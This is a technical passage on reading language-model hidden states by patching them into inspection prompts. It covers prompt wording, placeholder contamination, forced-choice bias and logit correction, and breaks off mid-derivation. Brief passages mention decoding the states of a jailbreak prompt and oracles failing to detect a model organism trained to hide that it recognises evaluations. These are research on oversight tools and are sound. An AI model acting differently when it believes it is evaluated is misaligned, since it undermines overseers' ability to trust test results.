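Given a passage followed by "Please summarize the previous passage", a chat model will summarise it. Chen and colleagues replace the passage with a placeholder, [X], and patch a hidden state into that position. Their simplest example is "[X] Please repeat the previous message". Repeating and summarising differ less clearly for a single vector than for ordinary text, because a vector has no wording to preserve. The paper doesn't compare the two requests.

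The default prompt in most of their experiments contains no request at all. It has four parts:

- a marker that opens the user's turn
- the placeholder [X], repeated five times
- a marker that closes the user's turn
- the words "Sure, I'll summarize your message:"

The researchers used LLaMA-2-Chat, whose chat training data had these markers around every user message. The markers therefore lead the model to process the patched state as a complete user message. The last part of the prompt is the start of the model's reply, which the researchers wrote and the model continues after the colon.

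When the placeholder comes right after the opening marker, the prompt's wording affects only what the model does with the patched state afterwards and can't change how the model processes the state itself. In a prompt such as "What is the meaning of X?", the words before X can also influence the patched position, as demonstrations do.

### Writing the start of the reply

If the reply were left blank, the model might respond to a message consisting of one strange vector with a question about what the user wants, a remark that the message seems to be empty, or a refusal. Chat models usually begin such replies with phrases like "I'm sorry" or "It looks like". A prefilled reply supplies the opening words instead. "Sure" already expresses agreement, and "I'll summarize your message:" makes a summary the most natural continuation. These few words therefore replace the instruction and also fix the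 format of the answer.

The model could still refuse by continuing with "You haven't written anything," but the prefilled words make this less likely. As a result, a model that gets nothing usable from the vector may invent a summary instead of asking for clarification, and the researcher loses a useful sign of failure. Chen and colleagues varied the target layer and model size but not the wording, so their experiments don't show how much the prefilled words contribute.

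The word "message" in an inspection prompt may also influence the decoded content. In one example, Chen and colleagues read the states of a prompt that used a row of exclamation marks to get a harmful answer. The early layers decoded as urgency and the later ones as a user in crisis. The model may have represented a distressed user, but an inspection prompt that presents the state as somebody's message also invites a description of the sender. A differently worded inspection prompt would help to separate the two explanations.

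### Asking for the meaning of a word

Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, treated the vector as a word instead. They wanted to label the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks hidden states down into many directions, each ideally standing for one concept. The usual way to label a feature is to collect texts that activate it and have a person or a large model look for a pattern. Kharlapenko and colleagues patched the feature's direction into the model and asked `What is the meaning of the word "X"?` They began the model's reply with `The meaning of the word "X" is "`.

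Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, use nearly the same template. They drop "the word", so the question is `What is the meaning of "X"?` and the reply begins `The meaning of "X" is`, again followed by an open quotation mark. They replace X with a reserved token with no ordinary meaning. Their main contribution is a small trained adapter that transforms the vector before the patch, but they also ran the template without the adapter.

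The opening "The meaning of X is" contains no agreement to help, unlike "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". Agreement is less necessary here because the wording already commits the model to giving a definition. The quotation mark that follows narrows the format further, since the model should write a phrase and then close the quotation. The closing mark shows the researcher where the description ends, whereas a summary has no natural end.

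The untrained readings often look like dictionary entries. Pepper and colleagues print an example for a feature that seems to respond to code for handling events, such as a mouse click. Depending on how strongly they scaled the vector, the model defined it as "a small hill or mound of earth", a device that detects and reports an event, or "a formal meeting or gathering". Only the second is close. They chose this example to show the benefit of their adapter, so it is weak evidence of how often the untrained prompt fails. But it shows that the template produces a confident definition whether or not that definition fits the feature.

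The question also determines which aspect of a feature the reading describes. One feature in Kharlapenko and colleagues' study responds mainly to the word "compile". When asked for the feature's meaning, the model explained the concept without giving the word. For another feature, which responds to words that begin with "Char", the model wrote "a give or gift", presumably from "charity", or described something charming. These answers make sense to a reader who already knows what the feature responds to, but nobody could work out the prefix from them.

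For such cases, Kharlapenko and colleagues tried the instruction `Repeat "X" four times exactly as it is written.` The prefilled reply is a numbered list with three copies of "X" and an opening quotation mark for the fourth. This is close to a repetition prompt, except that the demonstrations are copies of the placeholder. The instruction recovered the "Char" pattern to some extent. Its failures were also easier to recognise, because the model usually produced a blank or the word "repeat", copied from the instruction, whereas a failed meaning question often produces a fluent definition of something else.

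Their manual evaluation gives an idea of how much this choice matters. It covered 100 features where a judge model had found that the reading disagreed with the existing label, which GPT-3.5 had written from example texts. When they accepted a description of the concept as correct, only the reading was right for 33 features and only the existing label for 9. When they applied a stricter standard to the same readings, under which a definition of the concept was not enough, the counts were 20 and 21, and the meaning question no longer had an advantage.

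Researchers have studied smaller changes in wording less. One reader of the post replaced "word" with "concept" and "number" for a single feature and reported slightly different explanations when the vector was scaled up. The test was informal, but its result fits what Kharlapenko and colleagues saw at high scales, where readings became generic. One such reading was "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific", which is a fair definition of "word", the only noun in the question besides "meaning".

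The prompt in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) tells the model that someone will intervene on its hidden states, asks it to complete a sentence on that basis, and ends with "The target concept is:". It does not present the vector as a message or a word. The model has been trained on this exact prompt, so its success doesn't show whether the same explanation of the intervention would help an untrained model.

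### A choice between two answers

Open-ended readings are hard to score, so for their main accuracy test Chen and colleagues gave the model two answers to choose from. They generated 12,900 samples with TextWorld, a program that creates small text-based games, and used 3,400 of them for evaluation. In one sample, the player is in a bedroom with a wooden door, and the question is whether the door is open or closed.

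In the source prompt, the researchers told LLaMA-2-70B-Chat to keep track of the states of objects, described the scene and the player's actions, and ended with the name of an object. They took the hidden state at that name from various layers and patched it into a user message that contained only the placeholder. They prefilled the model's reply with a commitment to choose strictly between the two states, followed by "I think the current state of [entity] is:", with the object's name filled in. They randomized the order of the two options and counted a reading as correct if it contained the true state, so an answer that mentioned both states would also be correct.

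The readings were correct about 60% to 80% of the time, with better results from later source layers. Chen and colleagues describe this as recovering 60% to 80% of the information about an object's state, but a model that guesses between two options is right half the time. If the model knows the answer for a share k of the objects and guesses for the rest, its accuracy is

a = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2a − 1

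An accuracy of 60% then corresponds to answering without guessing for 20% of objects, and an accuracy of 80% to doing so for 60%. The results are clearly above chance, but less impressive than the raw accuracies make them seem.

The model might also beat chance by using general knowledge, for example that doors in games tend to be closed. Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by balancing the data until a linear probe given only the object's name, or only the scene, did no better than chance. An unpatched control would have tested the 70B model's prior directly, but they compared the readings only with probes.

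Those probes were trained on the other 9,500 samples or on small subsets of them. Let h be the hidden state, c₊ a vector for the true sentence ("wooden door is closed") and c₋ a vector for the false one. The probe learns a matrix W and answers correctly when

c₊ᵀWh > c₋ᵀWh

The inspection prompt did about as well as a probe trained on 100 samples. This was a good result in 2024 for a method that needs no training examples, but such a probe is a modest standard. Hidden states in this model have 8,192 dimensions, so W has about 67 million entries, too many to determine well from 100 samples.

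Smaller models did worse, largely because they failed to follow the instruction. The 70B model gave an answer other than the two options 3.84% of the time, compared with 17.68% for the 13B model and 27.17% for the 7B model. Invalid answers lower the score expected from guessing, so if the 7B model guessed whenever it chose an option, it would be right about 36% of the time instead of 50%. When Chen and colleagues excluded these answers, the smaller models had similar accuracy to the 70B model. A low score on a forced choice may therefore reflect a model's difficulty with the instruction rather than a lack of information in the state.

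### What open questions can find

The TextWorld prompt named the object and both possible states, so the vector had to supply only one bit of information. The test could not have revealed that the model was representing the antique trunk in the same room, because a forced choice can only test ideas the researcher already has.

An open question can recover a name that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In an example from Pepper and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B correctly continues "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens", and the meaning template can decode "Plato" from the hidden states in between. Without an adapter, the template produced the missing name at least once for 56.4% of 500 such questions.

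To find the name, though, Pepper and colleagues sampled ten descriptions at each of 20 token positions in each of 32 layers, or 6,400 per question. Even among the questions where both the untrained template and the adapter succeeded, only 0.38% of the untrained descriptions contained the name, or about 24 out of 6,400. A program could pick these out because it was searching for "Plato", but a researcher who didn't know what to look for would have had to find them among thousands of other descriptions.

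The model may also be able to answer an open question without using the patched state. Li and colleagues patched a single state into Llama 3.1 8B and asked "How will the assistant express itself?" The source text called for a creative style with metaphors from art and design, but the model answered about text-to-speech and machine learning, which is a reasonable answer for AI assistants in general. An advantage of "What is the meaning of X?" is that the model has to use the placeholder to give any specific answer.

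Some prompts fall between the two extremes. In one experiment on editing facts, Chen and colleagues began the reply with "Sure, the [category] mentioned in the message is:", where the category could be a city or a language. This makes the answer short and easy to check without listing the candidates, but the researcher still has to know which category to ask about.

### Comparing questions on the same states

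The most direct comparison of wordings comes from Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model nearly always recommends walking. Jo then read its hidden states with an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about patched states. As a basic check, the states came from the point where the model was already writing its recommendation. For 16 responses that recommended walking, the number of correct readings depended heavily on the question:

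| Question to the oracle | Correct readings |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

The states and positions were the same each time, so the first result must have failed because of the question, not the states. Naming the options probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because the second question doesn't name them and still did better than the first. Jo suggests that open questions about a future answer are unlike the ones the oracle was trained on. According to *Activation Oracles* (2025), the paper behind the oracle Jo used, the training included open questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" as well as yes/no questions. With only 16 responses, the gap between 7 and 11 could easily be due to chance.

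As a baseline, Jo also tested the oracle on states from unrelated texts about topics such as philosophy and recipes. It answered "drive" in 19 of 23 clear cases. The chance level for "walk" was therefore about 17%, not 50%, which makes the result of 11 out of 16 more convincing. But an answer of "drive" is very weak evidence. The question also put "drive" last, so the bias could be toward the word or its position.

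Rewording the question doesn't always help. The blog post *current activation oracles are hard to use* reports vague answers in tests on mathematics, physics and logic problems, whatever the type or phrasing of the question. Of 77 readings, 49.4% were vague or generic. A later conference paper, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, also reports that the oracles give confident but made-up answers when the prompt pushes for specifics.

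Asking a forced-choice question in both orders and averaging the results can remove the effect of option position. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, asked an oracle in both orders whether a model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. For each order, they subtracted the oracle's score for "deployment" from its score for "evaluation". If the state contributes a difference s and the oracle favours the last option by β, the two orders give s + β and s − β, which average to s. Randomizing the order, as Chen and colleagues did, balances this bias across a dataset but leaves it in each reading.

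The average can still contain a general preference for one of the words, like the preference for "drive". Donnelly and colleagues avoided this by testing only whether the score ranked responses where the model recognised an evaluation above the others, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. They had trained the inspected model to print a special symbol whenever it recognised an evaluation, so each response had a label. Even with these precautions, the oracle did not reliably recover the label.

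## The placeholder that receives the patch

A placeholder's own meaning shouldn't affect the answer, but the patch overwrites the placeholder in only part of the model. In "The official currency of x", the layers below the patch still process the letter "x", and its meaning can influence the decoded text. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination.

### How the original token survives the patch

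Attention moves information between positions. At each layer, the model computes a key and a value from the state at every position. The key determines how much weight later positions give to that position, and the value is the information they take from it. Leaving out details such as normalization, the key and value at the placeholder's position i* in layer ℓ are

k = W_K h(i*, ℓ − 1)

v = W_V h(i*, ℓ − 1)

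where W_K and W_V are trained matrices belonging to that layer. If a researcher patches in a vector after target layer ℓ*, the placeholder's position ends up with a mixture:

- In layers 1 to ℓ*, its keys and values come from the original placeholder.
- In the layers above ℓ*, they come from the patched vector.

The description prompt ends in "x". If that position is patched after layer 7 of Vicuna 13B, which has 40 layers, the model predicts the first output token from a position where the patch has erased the letter. That token is usually a colon, as in the demonstrations. The model then processes the colon from layer 1 upwards. In the first seven layers, the colon's position can attend to the keys and values of the letter "x". It can attend to those of the patched name only from layer 8. The same is true of every later word, and those words can also attend to the colon, whose state may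 already include information about "x".

Chen and colleagues apply the patch again each time the model generates a token. This doesn't stop the leak, because each run still starts from the placeholder's own embedding, the vector that represents it before layer 1.

### Long answers and late target layers

A one-token answer read at the patched position avoids contamination, but in a description all the informative words come after the colon.

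When a prompt has text after the placeholder, even the first output token can reflect the placeholder's own meaning. In `What is the meaning of "X"?`, the closing quotation mark, the question mark and the whole prefilled reply come after the placeholder.

The target layer determines how many layers process the original placeholder instead of the patched vector. If the patch is applied after layer 1 of 40, later tokens can attend to the placeholder in one layer and to the patched vector in 39. If it is applied after layer 30, they can attend to the placeholder in 30 layers and to the patched vector in only ten. By then the model may have finished much of its processing of those tokens. In the Diana example, the model needed only about six layers to identify a name.

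Ghandeharioun and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this when they used GPT-J to extract facts with prompts such as "The largest city in x". Success was highest when the source and target layers were both early or middle layers, and dropped when the target layer was late. They attribute the drop to the "x" that remains in the layers below the patch. Because they scored up to twenty tokens of output, most of that text could have been contaminated.

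Too few remaining layers could cause the same drop, as Chen and colleagues suggest for their own results. In a separate experiment on two-step questions, Ghandeharioun and colleagues also found that late patches worked badly, but in that case they suggest the model had already processed the relevant relation before the patch.

If contamination is responsible, a placeholder with a strong meaning should do more harm than a neutral one, and the gap should widen at later target layers. A shortage of layers should affect all placeholders about equally. An experiment that varied both the placeholder and the target layer could therefore distinguish the two explanations.

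### Patching at the embedding layer

Replacing the placeholder's embedding with the patched vector (target layer ℓ* = 0) eliminates contamination from the original token. No layer processes that token, so every key and value at its position comes from the patched vector.

Pepper and colleagues patch at this point. They note in an appendix that this makes their reserved placeholder token unnecessary, because a placeholder's meaning could leak only if the patch were applied at a later layer. In templates like theirs, which contain the placeholder in both the question and the prefilled reply, the researcher has to patch both copies, because an unpatched copy keeps its own meaning in every layer.

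Removing contamination doesn't guarantee a good reading. A state from the middle of a model can differ from a token embedding in size and content, and the first layers may not process it properly. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that all layers share a common representation, because each layer adds its output to a running total. If so, a vector should still work when inserted at a different layer.

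Pepper and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't always enough. They took vectors for Wikipedia topics from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and searched for the topic that best matched each reading. Without their trained adapter, the best match was correct for only 1.3% of the test topics, even counting the best of six attempts at different vector strengths, and the placeholder's meaning can't explain these failures.

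### From "Paris Hilton" to "x is a placeholder"

The clearest evidence of contamination comes from the entity descriptions, for which Ghandeharioun and colleagues patched each state into the same layer it came from. With the state for "Paris Hilton", Vicuna 13B generated a description of a hotel company at layers 2 to 4, "Socialite and television personality" at layers 5 and 6, "Placeholder for a variable or concept" at layer 7, and "x is a placeholder" by layer 10.

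A state taken from the name "Paris Hilton" has no information about the letter "x" in another prompt. The patch replaced that letter in the upper layers, and the tokens before it couldn't attend to it. The letter could therefore have reached the output only through its keys and values in the layers up to the patch, so it almost certainly contaminated this reading.

Other names lasted longer or broke down differently:

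- "Dwayne Johnson" gave correct descriptions at layers 3 to 6. At layer 7 the output was "Abbreviation for the United States", and from layer 8 it was about variables. Ghandeharioun and colleagues label all of these as contamination, although nothing in the layer 7 reading clearly points to "x".
- "James Bond" remained recognizable through layer 9. The reading at layer 10 was "Variable representing the number of the film in the James Bond series", which combines the patched name with the meaning of the placeholder.
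- "Queen Victoria" gave correct descriptions up to layer 10, the last one tested.

The model, the prompt and the placeholder were the same for all four names, so the target layer alone doesn't determine when contamination takes over. Perhaps some patched states influence later tokens more strongly than others.

The model may matter too. Ghandeharioun and colleagues print readings from Pythia 12B for four names up to layer 10, and none of these readings describes a variable or a placeholder. They ask why some models might be more susceptible, but these examples can't establish that Pythia is less susceptible than Vicuna, because only one name, "Will Smith", appears in both sets, and the printed readings for it stop by layer 3.

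### How much of the decline is due to contamination?

Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that contamination could also explain why Vicuna's description scores slowly fell after rising over the first five layers. They didn't count how many readings were contaminated or repeat the experiment with another placeholder, and they name both as future work.

The timing fits, since "Paris Hilton" and "Dwayne Johnson" were decoded incorrectly at layer 7. But the source and target layers increased together, so the state was also changing. A state from layer 10 may contain less information about the name and more about the word likely to come next.

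Some of the fall may even come from correct readings. At layers 4 to 8, the description of Queen Victoria gave her full title and the dates of her reign. At layer 10 it was "19th century British queen who ruled from 1837-1901", which is also correct but probably shares fewer words with the reference and so scores lower on RougeL. Rewording is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because the scores based on meaning showed a similar trend.

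Varying the source layer while keeping the target layer fixed is one way to separate these causes. Hussein and colleagues did this, but they also changed the scoring method, so their results don't show how much of the original fall a fixed target layer would have removed.

A more direct test would stop later tokens from attending to the placeholder in the layers up to the patch. If the scores no longer fell, contamination would be the likely cause. Ghandeharioun and colleagues propose another remedy, patching several tokens or layers at once. For example, a researcher could replace the placeholder's state at every layer up to the target layer with the source token's state from the matching layer. This would remove the "x", but the answer would draw on several hidden states, so it would no longer show what any one of them contains.

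### Choosing the token

Researchers have used various placeholders and patched them at different depths. The table lists the main choices and, for each, the number of layers that process the original token before the patch.

| Placeholder | Prompt | Layers before the patch |
|---|---|---|
| "x" | Entity descriptions | 1 to 10 |
| "?" | Repetition prompt | Same as the source layer |
| "[X]", five times | "Sure, I'll summarize your message:" | 3 |
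| Reserved special token | "What is the meaning of X?" | 0 |
| Replacement character, printed as "¿" | A compressed instruction | 2 |

An ideal placeholder would have no meaning of its own. The letter "x" is a poor choice because it often stands for an unknown quantity, which is what the contaminated readings describe. A question mark can suggest a gap or a question. This matters little in the repetition prompt if the researcher reads a single token at the patched position, but it could matter in a longer description.

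A reserved special token is a vocabulary entry that a model's developers leave unused. The model has had little or no chance to learn a meaning for it, so there should be little meaning to leak. But the model may process such an unfamiliar token unpredictably, and not every model has reserved tokens.

The "¿" placeholder comes from *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues, 2026). In the paper, it stands for U+FFFD, the character that software displays when it can't decode part of a text. Ardoin and colleagues chose this character because it is unlikely to have strong associations, is available in all models, and always forms exactly one token. It may not be entirely neutral, since a model could have learned to associate it with corrupted text.

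Tokenization matters because a patch replaces the state at one position. If a tokenizer splits "[X]" into a bracket, a letter and another bracket, a patch at the letter leaves both brackets in place. Chen and colleagues describe "[X]" as a single token. An "x" can also be a different token depending on whether a space comes before it, so a researcher needs to check which position holds the placeholder.

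Where to put the placeholder in the prompt is a trade-off. At the start, no other words influence it, but all the instructions come after it and can pick up its original meaning. Placing it at the end reverses both effects.

### A test of placeholders and positions

Ardoin and colleagues directly compared several placeholders and patch positions, but their aim was to compress an instruction into a single vector, not to read hidden states. The compression would save a model from processing the same text for every query. Their main experiments used the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B.

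In one task, the source prompt is "Give me the capital city of a country I name". The researchers save the states of all its tokens after layer 12, and a small trained network assigns a weight wᵢ to each state hᵢ. The compressed vector is the weighted sum

v = Σ wᵢhᵢ

They patch v into the placeholder at layer 2 of a second prompt. The placeholder is in the system message, the part of a chat prompt that usually contains general instructions. The user's message is just "Italy", and the model should answer "Rome".

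They trained the network on eight tasks: capitals, country codes, continents, currencies, the years of events, the creators of artworks, antonyms, and English-to-French translation. They then tested it on the same tasks with new instruction wordings and on three other tasks: French-to-English translation, chemical symbols, and addition.

| Condition | Eight training tasks, test set | Three new tasks |
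|---|---|---|
| Placeholder left unpatched | 34.03% | 18.45% |
| Placeholder patched with v | 85.35% | 63.01% |
| Full instruction as text | 86.92% | 94.95% |

Ardoin and colleagues measured accuracy with different placeholder tokens, and with none, while also moving the patch to positions before and after the placeholder. The replacement character was among the best choices, but only by a small margin. They conclude that the exact token matters little as long as it is neutral and the tokenizer always treats it the same way. Moving the patch had a clearer effect, as accuracy fell consistently with distance from the placeholder, whether the patch moved towards the beginning of the text or towards the answer.

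The small differences between tokens are expected with such an early patch, because only two of the model's 32 layers process the original placeholder, which leaves little opportunity for contamination. The result therefore supports using any neutral token with a patch at layer 2, but it doesn't show that the choice matters as little at layer 10 or 20. Ardoin and colleagues don't specify whether they retrained the network for each combination. Retraining could have let the weights adapt to a poor placeholder, while reusing the same network would have given an advantage to the placeholder used in training.

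Patching a token other than the placeholder lowers accuracy, but this doesn't show where in a prompt the placeholder should go. Moving only the patch overwrites another token, perhaps a chat-format marker or part of the user's message. It also leaves the placeholder unpatched, so the placeholder keeps its own meaning in every layer. Either change could reduce accuracy. To test the effect of position, the researchers would have to move the placeholder and the patch together.

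The task also differs from reading a single hidden state because the vector combines the states of a whole instruction, with weights trained to make the model answer correctly. The model has to carry out the instruction, which it might manage even if it couldn't describe it. Any output containing the expected word counted as correct, so a stray remark about the placeholder would not necessarily make an answer wrong.

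An earlier version of Ardoin and colleagues' method suggests that other parts of the setup can matter much more than the placeholder token. They built a vector with hand-picked weights and patched it into the base model, using queries such as ":France:" with the first colon as the placeholder. Accuracy on capitals was 85.1%, even though the colon already has a well-established use. The same construction reached only about 5.9% on the instruction-tuned model in its chat format, whichever layer they patched.

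### One placeholder or several

Chen and colleagues fill all five placeholders in their default prompt with the same vector after layer 3. They don't give a reason, but repetition could make later tokens attend more to the patched vector. Suppose each copy has the same attention score s, and let Z be the sum of the exponentiated scores of all other positions. The share of attention that goes to n copies is then

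n·eˢ / (n·eˢ + Z)

If a single copy would receive 10% of the attention, five copies would together receive about 36%, assuming they all have the same attention score. Their actual scores will differ, because the copies are at different positions and later copies can attend to earlier ones.

Repetition can strengthen contamination along with the signal, because all five positions still hold the original placeholder in the layers below the patch. With a patch after layer 3 of an 80-layer model, repetition can strengthen the signal in far more layers than the contamination, but the balance would be worse with a late patch. Five identical vectors might also lead the model to treat the message as a repeated word or a list.

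Chen and colleagues didn't vary the number of placeholders, so their experiments don't show whether five copies work better than one.

Gong and colleagues also repeat the placeholder, but they fill each copy with a different vector. They use one "x" for each token of the noun under inspection. If a tokenizer splits "broccoli" into three tokens, for example, the inspection prompt contains three copies of "x", which receive the states of the three tokens in order. InSPEcT pairs vectors with placeholders in the same way, and some trained readers accept several vectors at once.

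Gong and colleagues chose this arrangement "for simple implementation" and didn't compare it with patching only the noun's last token. Their ablations cover the strength of their bias correction and the sampling temperature. Using all the tokens may preserve more of the word, since the reading doesn't depend on the last token containing information from the earlier ones. But the answer reflects several hidden states, and their number varies from noun to noun. A noun with more tokens adds more patched vectors and more copies of the original "x", so a difference in accuracy between two nouns could partly reflect how the tokenizer splits them.

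## How wording and examples bias the answer

Even with a neutral placeholder, the rest of the prompt can favour a particular answer, and the model may answer from its general knowledge of whatever it recognizes in the patched state. The broccoli experiment by Gong and colleagues tests what happens when this knowledge conflicts with the source text.

### The purple broccoli test

The researchers save the hidden states at "broccoli" in the source prompt "Here is a purple broccoli" and patch them into "The color of x is green or purple?" Because "purple" comes before "broccoli", the saved states can include the color. But most text describes broccoli as green, so a model that recovers only the vegetable from the patch will tend to answer "green".

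Gong and colleagues set up the same conflict for 1,146 nouns. They counted how often colour words appeared with each noun in part of RedPajama, an open reconstruction of Llama's training data. They call the most frequent colour primary and the next most frequent secondary. The source prompt always gives the noun its secondary colour, and their measure, the show rate, is the share of responses that report it:

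SR = (responses that give the secondary colour) / (all responses)

Each score averages over both orders of the two options. A model that picked at random would score 50%, so a lower score means the answers are biased towards the primary colour.

The researchers then split the nouns separately for each model. They asked the model about each noun in plain text, once with the primary colour first and once with it second. If the model chose the primary colour both times, the noun went into the biased set; otherwise, it went into the unbiased set.

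| Model | Biased set | Unbiased set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 166 | 980 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 344 | 802 |
| Llama 3 8B | 483 | 663 |
| Qwen3 4B | 516 | 630 |

All four models had a lower show rate on the biased set. The drop ranged from 11.84% to 28.47% (presumably percentage points) and averaged 18.84%.

This gap probably overstates the harm from a contrary prior. The unbiased set contains every noun that failed the test for bias, including any for which the model chose the secondary colour both times. For those nouns the prior already favours the correct answer, so the model can score well without using the patched state. A cleaner comparison would limit the unbiased set to nouns for which the model had no consistent preference.

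Gong and colleagues trace the bias to word frequency. When the difference in frequency between a noun's two colours rose by one standard deviation, the odds of bias rose by a factor of 5.7 to 9.3, depending on the model. Frequency was still a poor predictor of which individual nouns were biased. Given one biased and one unbiased noun picked at random, the regression ranks the biased one higher only about 58% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

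A low show rate could also mean that the patched states contain little information about the colour. The researchers looked for the colour with the logit lens after adding a question such as "What color is broccoli?" to the source prompt. The added question comes after the original noun, so it can't change that noun's states. If they measured at a later token, the result doesn't show what the patched states contained.

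The patch also came late, about two thirds of the way up in three of the four models. The original "x" can therefore contaminate the answer over many layers, while the colour has few layers in which to reach the end of the question. This may have lowered all the scores, but it doesn't readily explain the gap between the two sets, because it applied equally to both.

### Telling the model to use only the evidence

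An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to use its general knowledge. Gong and colleagues tried three prefixes:

- Closed-Book: "Do not use outside or empirical knowledge, directly answer."
- Internal-Evidence: "Use only internal evidence from the input, exclude background knowledge."
- Data-Bound: "Answer strictly from the given data, avoid any external reasoning."

All three ask for much the same thing, so the scores should be similar if the readings depended only on the patched state and the meaning of the request. The table gives show rates for biased nouns in two of the four tasks. In the gender task, the source prompt pairs a noun with the gender the model doesn't associate with it, and the inspection prompt asks the model to choose "She" or "He".

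| Task and model | No prefix | Closed-Book | Internal-Evidence | Data-Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, Llama 2 7B | 37.05% | 48.70% | 49.09% | 47.59% |
| Colour, Llama 3.2 1B | 39.10% | 43.17% | 58.58% | 62.94% |
| Colour, Llama 3 8B | 23.40% | 32.40% | 24.43% | 24.32% |
| Colour, Qwen3 4B | 48.20% | 50.79% | 46.61% | 46.21% |
| Gender, Llama 2 7B | 24.06% | 36.04% | 41.70% | 37.92% |
| Gender, Llama 3.2 1B | 3.33% | 46.67% | 9.99% | 26.64% |
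| Gender, Llama 3 8B | 0.00% | 50.00% | 50.00% | 47.56% |
| Gender, Qwen3 4B | 34.78% | 2.17% | 8.70% | 2.17% |

On colour, one prefix raised Llama 3.2 1B's show rate by 4 points and another raised it by 24. The test used 344 nouns, each in both orders, so a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The prefix that worked best for Llama slightly lowered the show rate for Qwen3 4B. Across all 48 combinations of task (colour, culture or age), model and prefix, the prefix raised the show rate in 28, lowered it in 17 and made no difference in three.

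The gender results come from very few nouns. The full list has 106, and the scores for Qwen3 4B are consistent with a biased set of 23, each tested in both orders. If so, the model's drop from 34.78% to 2.17% would be a drop from 16 correct responses out of 46 to one. That is still a large change, but a single noun can change the score by more than four percentage points. The culture and age lists are even shorter, with 62 and 45 entries.

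Some of the apparent improvements may not involve the patched state. A model that always chooses the option in the same position scores exactly 50%, because the correct option is in that position half the time. Llama 3 8B went from 0% to exactly 50% on gender with two of the prefixes. It may have started reading the state, but it may equally have switched from giving the stereotypical pronoun to giving whichever pronoun came first.

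One of the gender templates also seems to allow a correct reading only by luck. As printed, the source prompt for occupations puts "man" or "woman" after the occupation, but the researchers patch the occupation's hidden states, which can't contain information about a later word.

The prefixes may be unreliable because they refer to "the input" and "the given data", but the only text the model receives is the question. The prompt doesn't identify the patched position as the evidence. A prefix that did might work better, though it would be another wording to test.

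### Examples in place of answer options

Gong and colleagues also replaced the question with a few-shot prompt. It lists several other nouns with their colours, each in the form "The color of [noun] is [colour]", and ends with "the color of x is". On the biased colour set, Llama 2 7B's show rate was 37.05% with the question and 5.42% with the examples. The other three models also did worse with the examples, by 12 to 30 percentage points.

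The few-shot prompt changed the answer format as well as adding examples, so the drop in the show rate doesn't establish that examples strengthen the model's prior. The question offers two colours, one of them correct, so random guessing would score 50%. The few-shot prompt leaves the answer open, so the model can also say "white" or "brown", which the show rate counts as failures just like "green". Random guessing would then score perhaps 10%. Gong and colleagues give the same explanation for the drop.

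The gender task supports it, since a sentence that needs a pronoun allows few answers even without a list of options, and three of the four models scored higher with examples than without. The age task fits less well. Llama 3 8B fell from 67.24% to 17.24% although the only intended answers were "young" and "old", perhaps because "the age of x is" can also lead to a number.

The examples all give nouns their secondary colours, so the prompt alone could lead the model to name a less usual colour. That would raise the show rate without any information from the patched state.

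To separate these effects, a researcher could test the two-option and open formats, each with and without examples. Another version could use the nouns' primary colours in the examples. If the readings changed with the colours in the examples, the examples would be influencing more than the format of the answer.

The effect of a prefix also depended on the format. On colour, the prefixes raised the show rate in 10 of 12 cases when the prompt was a question, but lowered it in 9 of 12 when the prompt was a set of examples. A wording that helps in one format may therefore not help in another.

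### What an unpatched control measures

A researcher can measure a prompt's bias by running it without the patch, instead of searching for a neutral prompt. Chen and colleagues do this with the score from the Mount Everest example. This relevancy score, as they call it, is each word's probability with the patch minus its probability without it.

As an invented example, suppose "green" and "purple" are the only possible answers. The patched run gives "green" a logit of 5 and "purple" a logit of 4.5, where a logit is a score before softmax turns it into a probability. The control gives "green" 6 and "purple" 2.

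| | Green | Purple |
|---|---|---|
| Patched run | 5 (62%) | 4.5 (38%) |
| Control | 6 (98%) | 2 (2%) |
| Relevancy score | −0.36 | +0.36 |

The model still answers "green", but the negative score shows that the patch made this answer less likely. The patch raised the probability of "purple" from 2% to 38%, which suggests that the state contains the colour. A researcher who looked only at the answer would miss this.

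The result depends on what fills the placeholder's position in the control run. Chen and colleagues leave the original placeholder there, so their control would be about the colour of "x". The figures above fit a control about the colour of broccoli. The letter "x" has no typical colour, so both options might get a logit of 3, or a probability of 50%. The relevancy score of "green" would then be 0.62 − 0.50 = +0.12, and "green" would appear to come from the patched state.

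The model gets from the state that the question is about broccoli, but it supplies the colour from general knowledge, as it may supply the dollar when a state contains only the United States. A control with "x" measures the preferences that come from the prompt, such as a tendency to choose common colours or the last option. A control with "broccoli" also measures the effect of what the model knows about broccoli. Running both would show whether a wrong answer comes from the wording or from that knowledge.

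Neither control is very informative when the correct answer matches the prior. If the source text describes green broccoli and the model answers "green", the control with the noun gives that answer almost the same probability, so the relevancy score is close to zero even though the state may contain the colour.

### Subtracting the control during generation

The relevancy score leaves the answer unchanged. BALOR (Bias Alignment through Logit Recalibration), the method that Gong and colleagues propose, uses the control to change the answer as the model generates it. At each step, it computes new logits for the whole vocabulary:

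new logits = (1 + α) · patched logits − α · control logits

The control is the same inspection prompt with the source noun in place of "x", as in "The color of broccoli is green or purple?" The parameter α sets the strength of the correction, and α = 0 leaves the patched run as it is. With α = 1, the invented example gives:

- green: 2 × 5 − 6 = 4
- purple: 2 × 4.5 − 2 = 7

The answer changes to "purple", with a probability of about 95%.

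A short rearrangement shows why. Let d_p be the lead of "purple" over "green" in the patched run, and d_c the same lead in the control. The lead after correction is

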